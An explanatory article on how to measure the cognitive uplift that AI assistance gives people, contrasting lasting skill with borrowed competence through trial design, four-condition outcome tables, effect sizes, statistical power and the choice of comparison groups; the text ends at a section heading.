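# Cognitive Uplift from AI Assistance: Measuring Lasting Skill and Borrowed Competence

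## What does it mean for a tool to make someone more capable?

Cognitive uplift is the change in human performance that access to an AI system causes, compared with a stated alternative such as a search engine, a textbook or no help at all. Researchers measure it by setting tasks in fields like programming, medicine or laboratory biology, giving some participants an AI system, and comparing the scores. Schools want to know whether pupils learn more, employers whether staff get more done, and governments whether a model would help an amateur make a weapon. People with AI often score higher, but they may have learned something they can do without the system, or the system may have done part of the work for them.

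Suppose a nursing student has to work out how fast to run an intravenous drip. She describes the problem to an AI system, follows its explanation and gets the rate right. An hour later, she tries the same kind of problem with different numbers and no AI, and gets it wrong. Her first answer shows that she and the system could solve the problem together, but it may reflect only the system's ability. She may still have learned something, such as which quantities matter, but not enough to solve the second problem. That problem may have been harder, or she may have been tired. The two results also don't show how she would have done if she had spent the time with a textbook instead.

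### Effects with a technology and effects of it

Educational psychologists had terms for this long before chatbots. In *Partners in Cognition*, Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991) distinguished effects *with* a technology from effects *of* it. An effect with a technology is an improvement that occurs while a person is working with it. An effect of a technology is what carries over when the person later works without it. Salomon (1990), in *Cognitive Effects With and Of Computer Technology*, had already described what carries over as a residue that lasts and applies beyond the original task. His later article *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* illustrates the difference with a pianist who plays more rhythmically with the aid of a metronome. Finding out whether the pianist also keeps better time a month later without the metronome would require listening again.

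The nursing student's correct answer, given with the AI's help, is like keeping time while a metronome ticks. Her wrong answer an hour later does not prove that the session taught her nothing. The session's effect is the difference between how she did and how she would have done without it. She might otherwise have left the page blank instead of slipping at the last step.

Salomon and colleagues argue that both effects depend on the user's mindful engagement, roughly whether the person is thinking about the work or just passing it along. If they are right, no tool has a fixed effect on skill. The same program could build lasting skill in someone who checks each step and none in someone who copies the answer, and a trial's average would combine the two.

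They also ask whether ability belongs to the person alone or to the person and machine together. The first view focuses on what the person retains after using the machine, and the second on how much better the two perform together. Perkins (1993) later took up the idea that thinking is spread across people, symbols and artefacts, and concentrated on effects with technology, meaning what people can do while using it.

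*Borrowed competence* is a neutral term for the part of a performance that disappears when the aid is removed. An accountant who cannot do long division without a spreadsheet and a pilot who cannot land without the autopilot have both borrowed some competence, but most people would worry only about the pilot. Some philosophers would object to the word "borrowed" because they count a tool that is always at hand as part of the user's mind.

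### Performance during practice and learning

Practice scores can be misleading measures of learning even without AI assistance. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) review decades of experiments on this problem in *Learning Versus Performance*. They define learning as relatively permanent changes in behaviour or knowledge that support long-term retention and transfer to new settings. Performance is what an observer can measure during practice or immediately afterwards, and it fluctuates. Teachers and researchers can't observe learning directly during a lesson, so they have to infer it from a later test.

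The classic demonstration is a 1979 experiment by Shea and Morgan, described by Bjork and Bjork (2019) in *The Myth that Blocking One's Study or Practice by Topic or Skill Enhances Learning*. A participant released a start button, grabbed a tennis ball, knocked over three of six hinged barriers in a set order and put the ball in a slot, which stopped the clock. Everyone practised three such patterns, with 18 trials of each. Half the participants finished all 18 trials of one pattern before starting the next. The other half did the same trials in random order.

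The blocked group was faster throughout practice, so an experiment that ended there would have favoured blocked practice. Shea and Morgan tested people again after ten minutes and after ten days, some in blocked order and some in random order, and the ranking reversed. On the random-order test ten days later, people who had practised in blocks did far worse than people who had practised in random order. They were slightly behind even on the blocked-order test, which should have suited them. The random group also did better on a pattern that neither group had practised.

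One explanation, which Lee and Magill proposed in the 1980s, is that a person repeating one movement can hold the plan for it in mind from trial to trial, while a person who keeps switching has to rebuild the plan each time. Rebuilding slows practice, but it is also what people need to do on a test ten days later. On this account, the blocked schedule works a little like an aid because it supplies part of the answer. Something similar happens in mathematics. In *The Effect of Interleaving Practice*, Taylor and Rohrer (2010) had children practise four kinds of problem, either one kind at a time or mixed. Mixing lowered the children's practice scores but doubled their scores a day later, apparently because they had become better at matching each problem to the right procedure, which children practising one kind at a time never had to do.

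Studies of physical guidance come closer to the AI case than studies of schedules, because a schedule is not a tool. Soderstrom and Bjork describe a 1968 experiment by Baker in which people learned to follow a target with a joystick, some while another person guided their movements. The guided group did better in training and on the first tests. Six weeks later the unguided group was ahead, and the guided group retained no more than people who had only watched.

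Practice scores can understate learning too. In 1930 Tolman and Honzik put rats in a maze every day for 17 days. Rats that found no food at the end made many errors. When the experimenters began feeding one such group on day 11, its errors fell at once to about the level of rats that had had food all along. The group had been learning the maze before then, even though its error counts didn't reflect it.

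Asking learners how much they have learned does not solve the problem. Bjork (1999) warned that learners' performance in training can mislead them, and later experiments support this. Simon and Bjork (2002) had people practise three keystroke patterns, each with a target time, and asked them every five trials how close they would come to the target the next day. The predictions followed that day's practice scores, so people who practised in blocks were grossly overconfident, while those with mixed practice were fairly accurate. When Kornell and Bjork taught people to recognise painters' styles, 78 percent did better on painters whose works they had seen mixed in with others, but 78 percent said afterwards that blocks had worked as well or better. A user's report that an AI tutor taught them a lot is mostly evidence of how the session felt.

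### What people mean by "uplift"

The word "uplift" has several technical uses, which do not all have the same origin. In machine learning, *uplift modelling* estimates which individuals will respond most to a treatment, such as an advertisement, so that an organisation can target them. A 2017 review covers that literature. Ayoola and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, compare the uses in a glossary and treat this one as unrelated to how AI researchers now use the word.

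In AI safety, uplift means an increase in human capability from AI access, and researchers focus on whether that increase creates risk. They mainly discuss chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and in 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute described uplift studies in terms of bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. In research on human performance, including 2025 guidance from the research organisation RAND, the word covers any measurable improvement from AI access, dangerous or not. OpenAI has occasionally used it to mean the gain of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison.

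Ayoola and colleagues rightly think the safety and performance communities are asking the same basic question in different frames, but those frames tend to lead to different scores. An attacker who succeeds only with the chatbot open has still succeeded, so a safety researcher cares mainly about effects with the technology, meaning what people can do while using it. A school cares at least as much about effects of the technology, meaning what students can later do without it.

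Both communities also use the word "uplift", which presumes an improvement. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience running such studies. They accept "human uplift study" as the consensus label but call it a misnomer, since some of these studies find no improvement. Ayoola and colleagues prefer "treatment effect", which can be positive, negative or zero. The older word does little harm as long as it means a change in either direction and whoever uses it names the alternative.

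Ayoola and colleagues also offer a template for reporting results, with slots for the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the change and its uncertainty, the human outcome, the alternative, and the period of the study. A researcher could fill in every slot without mentioning whether people could use the AI during the test.

### How a trial isolates an effect

Nobody can observe the nursing student over the same hour both with and without her AI session, so a *randomised trial* compares groups instead. Researchers assign people by chance to AI access or to something else, so that on average the groups differ only in what they receive. If people chose for themselves, the keener or more skilled ones might choose the AI more often, and researchers would then mistake their skill for an effect of the AI.

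The *comparison group* is the participants who do not get the AI system under study, together with whatever they get in its place. Researchers sometimes call this group the baseline, but they also use that word for scores from before the trial. Those earlier scores cannot replace a comparison group, because people also improve with practice and time. Analysts often compare participants by the group they were randomly assigned to, even if some of the AI group never used the system. This comparison measures the effect of offering access to the system, which may be smaller than the effect of using it.

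Tests come in different units, so researchers often convert a difference into an *effect size*, written *d*. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. If one group averages 70 points, the other 65, and the standard deviation is 10, then

*d* = (70 − 65) / 10 = 0.5.

If scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the higher-scoring group would then score above about 69 percent of the other group. The same five-point difference on a test with a standard deviation of 25 would give a *d* of only 0.2.

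Mixed practice is a real example. Rohrer, Dedrick and colleagues published a trial in 2020 with 787 seventh-grade students in 54 mathematics classes. According to IES, the research arm of the US Department of Education, students with more mixed practice averaged 61 percent on an unannounced test, compared with 38 percent for the others (*d* = 0.83, which implies a standard deviation of about 28 points). That is a very large effect for a change in the order of homework problems.

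A *confidence interval* is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. Statisticians usually report a 95 percent interval, calculated with a method that would capture the true value in 95 of every 100 repetitions of the trial. Matuschak, whose research notes quote the paper, gives the interval as 0.68 to 0.97, far from zero. This is probably too narrow. It almost exactly matches the result of the simple formula for 787 students assigned individually, but this trial assigned whole classes. Classmates share a teacher and tend to resemble one another, so 787 of them provide less information than 787 strangers would.

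A larger replication is under way, and its early results show a much smaller effect. *Scaling Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (Matlen, 2026) reports on 813 students in eight districts, tested four weeks after practice ended. The mixed group averaged 0.09 and the blocked group −0.08 on a scale with a standard deviation of about 1, for an effect size of 0.18. The result just missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance, since the 95 percent interval, roughly −0.01 to 0.37, includes zero. The data cover only two of three planned cohorts, and the trials are not identical because these students worked on an online platform, but the drop from 0.83 to 0.18 is large.

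Motor skills follow a similar pattern. Czyż and colleagues (2024) pooled studies of transfer and found that random practice had an advantage of 0.75 in laboratory experiments and 0.34 in applied settings, where the difference was not statistically significant. Shea and Morgan's reversal remains good evidence that a group that scores better during practice can score worse later. The benefit of mixed practice in an ordinary classroom or gym is much less certain.

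*Statistical power* is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers commonly aim for 80 percent. At the usual significance threshold, a trial with two equal groups needs about 16/*d*² people in each group to detect an effect of *d* standard deviations. That is about 23 people per group for an effect of 0.83 and nearly 500 for an effect of 0.18. Trials that assign whole classes rather than individuals need more people.

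Many AI trials are small by this measure. Across the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, the median number of participants was 110. An evenly split trial of that size has 80 percent power only for effects a little above 0.5, and would detect an effect of 0.18 about one time in six. A null result from such a trial is weak evidence that AI made no difference. Comparisons between subgroups need even larger samples. In an example from Ayoola and colleagues, a trial large enough to detect an overall effect of 0.4 has only 10 percent power to detect a plausible difference between the effects on novices and experts.

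## Which quantities should a study measure?

Researchers have to decide what to estimate, even when their sample is large enough to estimate it precisely. Participants can have access to an AI system during practice, during the test, both or neither. These four conditions can produce four different average scores, so the apparent effect of AI depends on which two a study compares.

### Four scores from two choices

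Suppose a nursing school gives its students a month of practice on dosage problems, followed by a 100-point test. *Y*ᵢ(*p*, *t*) is the score that student *i* would get. The value of *p* is 1 if she practises with AI and 0 if she practises without it. The value of *t* is 1 if she has the AI during the test and 0 if she does not. So *Y*ᵢ(1, 0) is the score she would get after practising with AI and taking the test without it.

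Statisticians call these scores *potential outcomes*, because each is what would happen to the same student under one pair of conditions. Nobody can observe all four for one student, so write *M*(*p*, *t*) for the average of *Y*ᵢ(*p*, *t*) over all the students. If the school assigns students to the four conditions by chance, each group's average estimates the matching *M*. Here are some invented values:

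| | Test without AI | Test with AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Practice without AI** | *M*(0, 0) = 60 | *M*(0, 1) = 80 |
| **Practice with AI** | *M*(1, 0) = 52 | *M*(1, 1) = 85 |

Three differences matter most:

- Assisted gain: *M*(1, 1) − *M*(0, 0) = 85 − 60 = 25
- Retained gain: *M*(1, 0) − *M*(0, 0) = 52 − 60 = −8
- Removal drop: *M*(1, 1) − *M*(1, 0) = 85 − 52 = 33

The retained gain and the removal drop add up to the assisted gain (−8 + 33 = 25). This holds whatever the four scores are, because *M*(1, 0) is added once and subtracted once. These students score 25 points more with AI in both practice and the test than they would have with no AI. If they practise with AI but take the test without it, they score 8 points less than if they had practised alone.

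The notation assumes that "practice with AI" is the same for everyone and that one student's score does not depend on what her classmates receive. Both assumptions can fail. Paskov and colleagues interviewed experts who described models that changed mid-study and participants who passed on what they had learned from the AI. A study must also keep the test, the delay before it and the other permitted resources the same across the conditions it compares.

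The removal drop may simply reflect how useful the tool was, as Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*. In the example, students who had never practised with the AI would also score 20 points lower on the test without it. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, Trattner (2026) proposes measuring both the retained gain and the removal drop in research on fact-checking. Trattner calls the removal drop "tool-removal cost" but concedes that it measures the current advantage of having the tool, not lost skill.

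Even the −8 does not show that anyone became less skilled. If all the students would have scored 40 before the month began, the AI group gained 12 points and the other group gained 20. The retained gain also depends on what AI practice is compared with. In Trattner's invented example, people score 70 percent after practising with AI, 70 percent after practising without it and 60 percent after no extra practice. The retained gain is zero compared with practice without AI and 10 points compared with no extra practice.

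### Two ways to divide the same gain

The same 25 points also divide into 20 for the immediate effect of the tool and 5 for skill at using it. Students who practised alone average 60 on the test without the AI and 80 with it, a difference of 20. Students who had the AI for both practice and the test average 85, which is 5 points higher.

Practising with AI therefore seems to cost 8 points or to add 5, and having the AI on the test seems to be worth 33 points or 20. The two accounts disagree by 13 each time. That number is the *interaction*, the amount by which the tool's value depends on how people practised:

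*M*(1, 1) − *M*(1, 0) − *M*(0, 1) + *M*(0, 0) = 85 − 52 − 80 + 60 = 13.

Those 13 points appear only when a student has the AI during both practice and the test. Splitting the 25-point total into −8 and 33 attributes them to having the tool on the test, while splitting it into 20 and 5 attributes them to practice. The data give no reason to prefer either split. A researcher could list the interaction separately, as 25 = −8 + 20 + 13, but publishing all four averages is the simplest remedy.

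Epidemiologists have the same problem with diseases that have joint causes. Pearce and Greenland (2022) describe a hypothetical group with 35 cases of disease among people exposed to both smoking and asbestos. Removing smoking alone would prevent 30 cases and removing asbestos alone would prevent 25. These add up to 55, more than the 35 cases that occurred, because the 21 cases that needed both exposures are counted twice. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats a starker example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug and a certain protein each do nothing without the other. An AI system could be like that if it were useless to anyone who hadn't practised with it. The whole gain would then belong to the tool on one account and to practice on the other.

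A trial at a Chinese teaching hospital filled in all four cells. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, randomly assigned 336 medical trainees to four groups of 84. Everyone attended a lecture and then a 25-minute video workshop on ten lung scans, either with or without an AI system's markings and predictions. The trainees then judged whether 30 new scans showed cancer, again with or without the AI. These are the percentages they got right:

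| | Test without AI | Test with AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Workshop without AI** | 67.8 | 75.5 |
| **Workshop with AI** | 71.0 | 81.3 |

The assisted gain was 13.5 points. It splits into a retained gain of 3.2 and a removal drop of 10.3, or into an immediate effect of 7.7 and a further 5.8 from the AI workshop. A removal drop of 10 points can therefore accompany real but modest learning. The interaction was 2.6 points (5.8 minus 3.2), but the published standard errors give it a 95 percent interval of about −0.7 to 5.9, so it may be due to chance.

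"Skill at using it" describes that 5.8 only loosely. The trainees had watched a video of AI-marked cases and had not operated the system, so some of what they gained was probably knowledge of lung scans. They also took the test straight after the workshop, and the 3.2 points may not have lasted.

### The scores that a two-group trial leaves out

Of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, 15 were randomised trials comparing AI access with a control condition. In the nursing example, an ordinary two-group trial would measure only the 60 and the 85, giving an uplift of 25 points, and not the 52 or the 80. If the students who practised with AI scored 75 without it instead of 52, the retained gain would be +15 instead of −8, but the measured uplift would still be 25 points.

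Many trials have no separate practice stage, so people who are new to the tool will produce something closer to the 80 than the 85. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice would show little uplift, but that the same person might succeed after six months of learning about generative AI. A small effect in a short trial may therefore understate what practised users could do.

A high assisted score is also a poor predictor of what a person can do alone. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.31 between the assisted and unassisted scores of the 97 participants who used AI, so people who did better with the AI tended to do somewhat worse without it. The correlation is modest, and because it compares individuals within the AI group, it doesn't measure whether the group as a whole gained or lost. The AI group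 rated its success in the unassisted round higher than the comparison group rated its own, but it did not perform reliably better.

A study could get the 52 by also testing the AI group without AI, which is enough to split the 25 into −8 and 33. To separate the tool's immediate effect from skill at using it, the study would also need the 80, which comes from people who practise alone and then use the AI on the test.

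### The AI on its own

Researchers can't tell from these four scores whether the person contributed anything. For that, they need a fifth score, from the AI working alone on the same test. Suppose it is 88. The students who practised and took the test with AI scored 85, so on average a student's involvement lowered the result by 3 points. The AI still raised the students' scores by 25 points compared with taking the test without it.

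This pattern is common. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effects from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (in Hedges' *g*, which is *d* corrected for small samples), but did 0.35 worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step, so individual entries may contain errors. But the team's 2024 analysis, of mostly older kinds of AI, had found the same pattern, with a gain of 0.64 over people alone and a shortfall of 0.23 against the better of the two.

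Only 171 of the 1,955 effects (under 9 percent) came with a score for the AI working alone. The studies that reported one may not be typical, since researchers might be more inclined to test the AI alone on tasks it does well. For the rest, readers can't tell from the published comparison whether the person using AI did better than the AI would have done alone.

How well a person and an AI perform together seems to depend heavily on which of them is stronger. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 analysis, combinations beat the better partner by 0.46 when the person was stronger and fell short of it by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. In one judgement task from that analysis, described in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), people alone were right 55 percent of the time, people with AI 69 percent and the AI alone 73 percent. The combination was therefore 14 points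 more accurate than people alone but 4 points less accurate than the AI alone.

In the hospital trial, too, the AI alone scored slightly higher than the trainees who had AI at both stages. It classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly, or 83.3 percent, compared with 81.3 percent for the trainees. However, when He and colleagues simulated committees of three such trainees voting by majority, the committees reached 88.8 percent, so the trainees evidently knew something that the AI did not. An AI-alone score is also only available for tasks that the AI can finish alone. A chatbot can plan a laboratory procedure, for example, but someone else has to carry it out.

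### Why "share of the gain retained" misleads

Dividing the retained gain by the assisted gain is a poor way to summarise a trial, because the ratio can mislead when either gain is negative. In the nursing example it is −8/25, or −32 percent, which is hard to interpret as a share of anything. If the assisted gain were −4 and the retained gain −8, the "share retained" would be 200 percent, which would make the tool look effective even though it made people worse in both conditions. The same problem arises when analysts split effects into direct and indirect parts, and Shellenberger (2024) warns in lecture slides that the "proportion mediated" can exceed 100 percent or turn negative when the parts have opposite signs.

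The ratio of retained gain to assisted gain is unstable when the assisted gain is small, because a point or two of noise in the denominator can double the ratio or reverse its sign. The ratio can be imprecise even when the denominator is reliable. In the hospital trial, the share retained was 3.2/13.5, or 24 percent, but the 95 percent interval for the retained gain ran from 0.2 to 6.3 points. If the 13.5 is treated as exact, the interval for the share runs from 1 to 47 percent.

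The share can also rank tools in the wrong order. A tool with an assisted gain of 10 and a retained gain of 5 has a share of 50 percent. Another with gains of 40 and 8 has a share of 20 percent, even though its users learned more and did better while using it.

### Ceilings and floors

A test understates differences in skill when most scores are close to the maximum. Suppose the nursing school had used an easier test on which the AI alone scored 99. Both groups with AI on the test might then average 98, and the 5 points for skill at using it would disappear. Without AI, the groups might average 90 and 87 instead of 60 and 52, so the retained gain would change from −8 to −3. The school might conclude that the way students practised hardly mattered, even though only the test had changed.

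Ceiling effects can also make AI appear to equalize skill. On a 100-point test, a novice who scores 50 without AI has 50 points to gain, while an expert who scores 92 has only 8. If both reach 98 with AI, the novice gains eight times as much as the expert, but part of that difference comes from the test's maximum score. Better models make the problem worse, since a test that was hard for someone using last year's system may be trivial for someone using this year's.

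Very hard tests have the opposite problem. If hardly anyone can answer the questions unassisted, two groups that learned different amounts will both score near zero. Trattner recommends piloting the questions for ceilings and floors before the trial. The pilot should include people with and without the AI, because the same questions can be too easy for one group and too hard for the other. He and colleagues used ten easy, ten medium and ten hard scans, which at least leaves room for scores to rise or fall.

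### Points, ratios and odds

Even with a good test, the same result can look large or small depending on which measure a study reports. Suppose 60 percent of people pass without AI and 85 percent pass with it. The difference is 25 percentage points. The *risk ratio*, the pass rate with AI divided by the pass rate without it, is 85/60 = 1.42, so a researcher could report a 42 percent improvement, or a 62.5 percent cut in failures, from 40 percent to 15. The *odds ratio* is the odds of passing with AI divided by the odds without it, where the odds are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. Here it is (85/15) / (60/40) = 3.8. Readers often take this to mean that people are nearly four times as likely to pass with AI, which is impossible when 60 percent already pass without it.

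The choice can also decide who seems to benefit more. These figures are invented:

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate without AI | 10% | 60% |
| Pass rate with AI | 20% | 75% |
| Difference in percentage points | 10 | 15 |
| Risk ratio for passing | 2.0 | 1.25 |
| Risk ratio for failing | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Odds ratio for passing | 2.25 | 2.0 |

Experts gain more in percentage points and cut their failures by a larger proportion, but novices have the larger ratio of pass rates and the larger odds ratio. A claim that AI "helps novices most" is therefore incomplete unless it names the scale. *Interaction* has the same ambiguity in epidemiology. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* explains that researchers can measure the joint effect of two exposures by ratios or by differences.

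In Bastani and colleagues' 2025 trial of AI help in high-school mathematics, students with unrestricted GPT-4 scored 48 percent higher than the comparison group in practice and 17 percent lower on a later exam without AI, according to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026). *CauProphet* (2026), a paper about AI agents that analyse data, reports the same results as a gain of 13.7 points and a loss of 5.4 points on a 100-point scale. The percentages are much larger because the comparison group's scores were low, at roughly 29 points in practice and 32 on the exam, calculated from the two sets of figures. Both versions are correct, but "17 percent worse" sounds like a larger loss than 5.4 points. *CauProphet* gives a 95 percent interval of −9.8 to −1.0 points for the exam result, but Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues found that the evidence for a loss depends on how one allows for the small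 number of classes.

Another advantage of points is that they add, so the retained gain plus the removal drop equals the assisted gain. Ratios multiply instead, so in the nursing example 85/60 equals 52/60 times 85/52. Standardised effect sizes may do neither. Suppose the standard deviation is 20 points without AI and 10 with it, because the tool evens out the scores. If each comparison uses its own pooled standard deviation, the retained gain is −0.40 and the removal drop is 2.09, which sum to 1.69, but the assisted gain is 1.58. Using a single standard deviation throughout would fix this. Trattner prefers percentage points with intervals, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls for the original units alongside any standardised effect, which together let readers calculate the other measures.

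### Speed, quality and catching errors

A study also has to choose what its score measures. Imagine that AI lets a student attempt 12 problems in an hour instead of 8, with 75 percent correct either way. The number of correct answers rises by half, from 6 to 9, but accuracy stays the same. A time limit makes faster work look like better work. Without one, people may use the time they save to check their work, or not use it at all. As Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge, putting speed, accuracy and creative quality on one standardised scale does not make them equally valuable.

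Speed is an especially poor proxy for learning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, which analyses millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform, found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and the knowledge they built. Completion times alone would have made the change look like a benefit. The students were not randomly assigned, so the causal evidence is weaker than a trial's.

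Different aspects of quality can move in opposite directions. In the hospital trial, having the AI only during the test raised trainees' overall accuracy by 7.7 points because they gave far fewer false alarms. But they recognised only 71 percent of the cancers, compared with 79 percent for trainees with no AI. A hospital that considers missed cancers worse than unnecessary follow-ups might reasonably prefer the results without AI.

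An average score can also hide how well a student catches the AI's errors. In the earlier example, the AI scores 88 and the student scores 85 with it. If the test has 100 one-point questions, the student might have corrected 6 of the AI's 12 errors and spoiled 9 of its correct answers, since 88 + 6 − 9 = 85. Another student who corrected none and spoiled 3 would also score 85. The first student would be far more useful when the AI was performing badly.

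He and colleagues published enough detail to separate the two. Among trainees who had the AI for the test, those from the ordinary workshop overruled it on 22.8 percent of the scans it had got right, compared with 15.5 percent for those from the AI workshop. On the scans it had got wrong, the rates were similar, at 66.7 and 65.5 percent. So essentially all of the AI workshop's 5.8-point advantage came from overruling fewer correct answers. However, the AI misjudged only five scans, so the trial had little chance of detecting a difference in how often trainees caught its errors.

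The study also used a stricter definition, under which the AI counted as diagnosing cancer only if it put the probability at 95 percent or more. Under this definition, the AI-workshop group did overrule wrong answers more often, 81.2 percent of the time compared with 70.5 percent. But a trainee who saw a probability of 80 percent and diagnosed cancer would count as overruling the AI even though she had gone along with it, so this is weak evidence of better judgement.

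To measure how well people catch an AI's errors, a study needs enough errors in the AI's advice. If the assistant is always correct, the best strategy is to accept everything, and a person who can't spot errors will score as well as one who can. Trattner suggests using tasks where mistakes are harmless, varying whether the AI's advice is correct independently of how hard the questions are, and reporting responses to right and wrong advice separately.

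## What should the comparison group be given?

The size of an uplift figure depends on what the comparison group had instead of the AI. Suppose the nursing students who practise and take the test with AI average 85 points, as before. Here is how they might compare with five other groups, in invented numbers:

| What the comparison group gets | Its score | Uplift | What the uplift estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
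| A month on an unrelated course, then the test with no aid | 45 | 40 | Dosage practice and the AI together |
| Dosage practice and the test with no aid | 60 | 25 | AI, for someone who would otherwise work alone |
| Dosage practice and the test with a search engine | 68 | 17 | AI, for someone who already has the internet |
| Dosage practice and the test with last year's AI | 81 | 4 | The upgrade |
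| Dosage practice and the test with a human tutor | 87 | −2 | Replacing tutors with AI |

All five estimates could be correct. A government worried about amateurs who can already search the web needs the estimate of 17. A school that would otherwise hire tutors needs the estimate of −2, along with the cost of each option. The estimate of 40 is the least useful because nobody can tell how much of it came from a month of practice.

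Choosing what to give the comparison group is one of nine problems that Paskov and colleagues identified from interviews with experts. The others include measurement, recruitment, expectations, documentation and how far results apply to later models. The researchers contacted 53 experts and interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025. Only one of the 16 worked at an AI company. The interviews are good evidence that these problems occur, but they can't show how much each one distorts a typical result.

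The experts described comparison groups given basic internet search, other software or human experts to consult. One pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had GitHub's AI assistant Copilot, so a trial of Copilot measures what it adds to autocomplete. The proposed remedy is for researchers to say which tool or way of working the AI replaces, and to agree on standard sets of permitted tools for common settings such as academic research.

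Researchers can misread even a comparison they chose deliberately. *Empowering Clinical Trial Design through AI* (2025) describes a 36-person trial of PowerGPT, an AI tool for statistical power calculations. The comparison group could use textbooks, statistical software and Google, but no AI, so any difference between the groups includes whatever an ordinary chatbot would have contributed. According to the paper, this design made it possible to attribute any difference to PowerGPT specifically rather than to AI assistance in general, but that would have required giving the comparison group an ordinary chatbot.

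In Microsoft's field experiment with over 6,000 workers, reported in *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), most of the workers could also use other AI tools such as ChatGPT. The experiment therefore measured what an AI built into Word and Outlook added to whatever AI tools they already had. A small effect would not mean that AI makes little difference to office work.

A trial can also include several comparison groups. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned adults to a chatbot, a single AI-written message, material written by experts, or neutral reading. The trial measured intention to get screened rather than a skill, but a school could use the same design to compare an AI tutor with a textbook and with nothing. The drawback is that dividing participants among more groups makes small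 differences harder to detect. The trial aimed for 1,096 participants, or 274 per group, which gives 80 percent power to detect a difference of about 0.24 standard deviations between any two groups. Splitting the same number of participants into two groups of 548 would give the same power to detect a difference of about 0.17.

### Practice effects and groups that wait

People usually score higher the second time they take a test, even if nobody has taught them anything in between. They know the format, spend less time on the instructions and may remember some of the questions. Psychologists call this a *practice effect*.

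In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles without AI, then a set on which they could request AI help, then more without it. Those who never requested help still improved substantially from the first unassisted test to the last. This probably overstates the effect of simply retaking a test, because they may have been quicker learners than those who did request help, and the middle set gave them extra practice.

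A group that takes both tests and waits in between shows how large the practice effect is. Suppose the waiting group rises from 50 to 56 while the AI group rises from 50 to 64. Subtracting the practice effect leaves 8 points, but the AI group also spent hours on the subject, dealt with researchers who took an interest in its progress, and may have tried harder on the second test as a result. If a third group spent the same hours with a textbook, had the same contact with the researchers, and rose to 61, the AI would account for only 3 of the 8 points. Trials of brain-training games had the same problem, so the better ones give the comparison group some other activity.

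Giving both groups the same practice is harder when the tool makes people faster. The AI group completes more problems in the same time, so matching the number of problems gives the comparison group more practice time. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave both groups the same problems. In two of their three experiments, they also gave the comparison group a sidebar of study material that disappeared when the other group's AI did, so that both groups lost something.

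A big advantage of waiting groups is that they are cheap. An expert told Paskov and colleagues that companies often release a product in phases anyway, so researchers could compare people who have it with people still waiting for it. If the order of release depends on something like server capacity rather than on who is keenest, this comes close to a randomised trial. The result would still include any effects of novelty and attention, but an employer adopting the tool would see those effects too, at least at first.

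### When the comparison group uses AI anyway

In a drug trial, people in the comparison group usually can't get the drug. One of Paskov and colleagues' experts expected far more cheating in AI trials, especially when the comparison group has internet access. Researchers call this *contamination*.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports an unusually careful attempt to measure AI use in the comparison group. In that group, 31 percent of participants left the experiment's web page during the task. The researchers found direct evidence of possible AI use for 6 percent of the group. For another 7 percent, the length of the answer jumped as abruptly as it did when people in the AI group used their assistant. The total is 13 percent, but the true figure may be higher because both checks would have missed anyone who consulted a phone without leaving the page.

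AI use was therefore about 70 percentage points more common in the AI group than in the comparison group, not 100. If being in one group or the other affects scores only through AI use, researchers can correct for this:

effect of using AI = difference in average scores / difference in the share using AI.

A 7-point difference between the groups would then imply an effect of 7 / 0.70 = 10 points for the people whose AI use depended on their group. The correction also assumes that the AI tools people find for themselves work about as well as the one in the study. In a long trial of an older model, the tools people find might work better.

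The experts' suggestions include monitoring the comparison group, lending it laptops that block AI sites, and offering an amnesty afterwards so that people can admit to cheating without penalty. Some researchers then remove the cheaters from the data, but if struggling people cheat more, this leaves an unusually able comparison group and makes the AI look less useful. It would be better to keep them and apply the correction above. Prizes for high scores imitate real stakes, but they also give the comparison group a reason to cheat.

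AI can also affect the comparison group indirectly, when AI users pass on what they have learned. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends assigning whole classes or teams to the same group to prevent this. Another option is to schedule the groups at different times. A gap of a few hours is harmless, but with a gap of months, the groups may differ in how familiar they are with AI.

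Even honest participants may now use AI by accident, because search engines display AI-written answers. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked people to give up chatbots for four days and offered those who found it hard two browser extensions, one of them called "Bye Bye, Google AI". An "internet only" comparison group from 2023 may have had quite different tools from one in 2026.

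### Differences in skill and changes in the model

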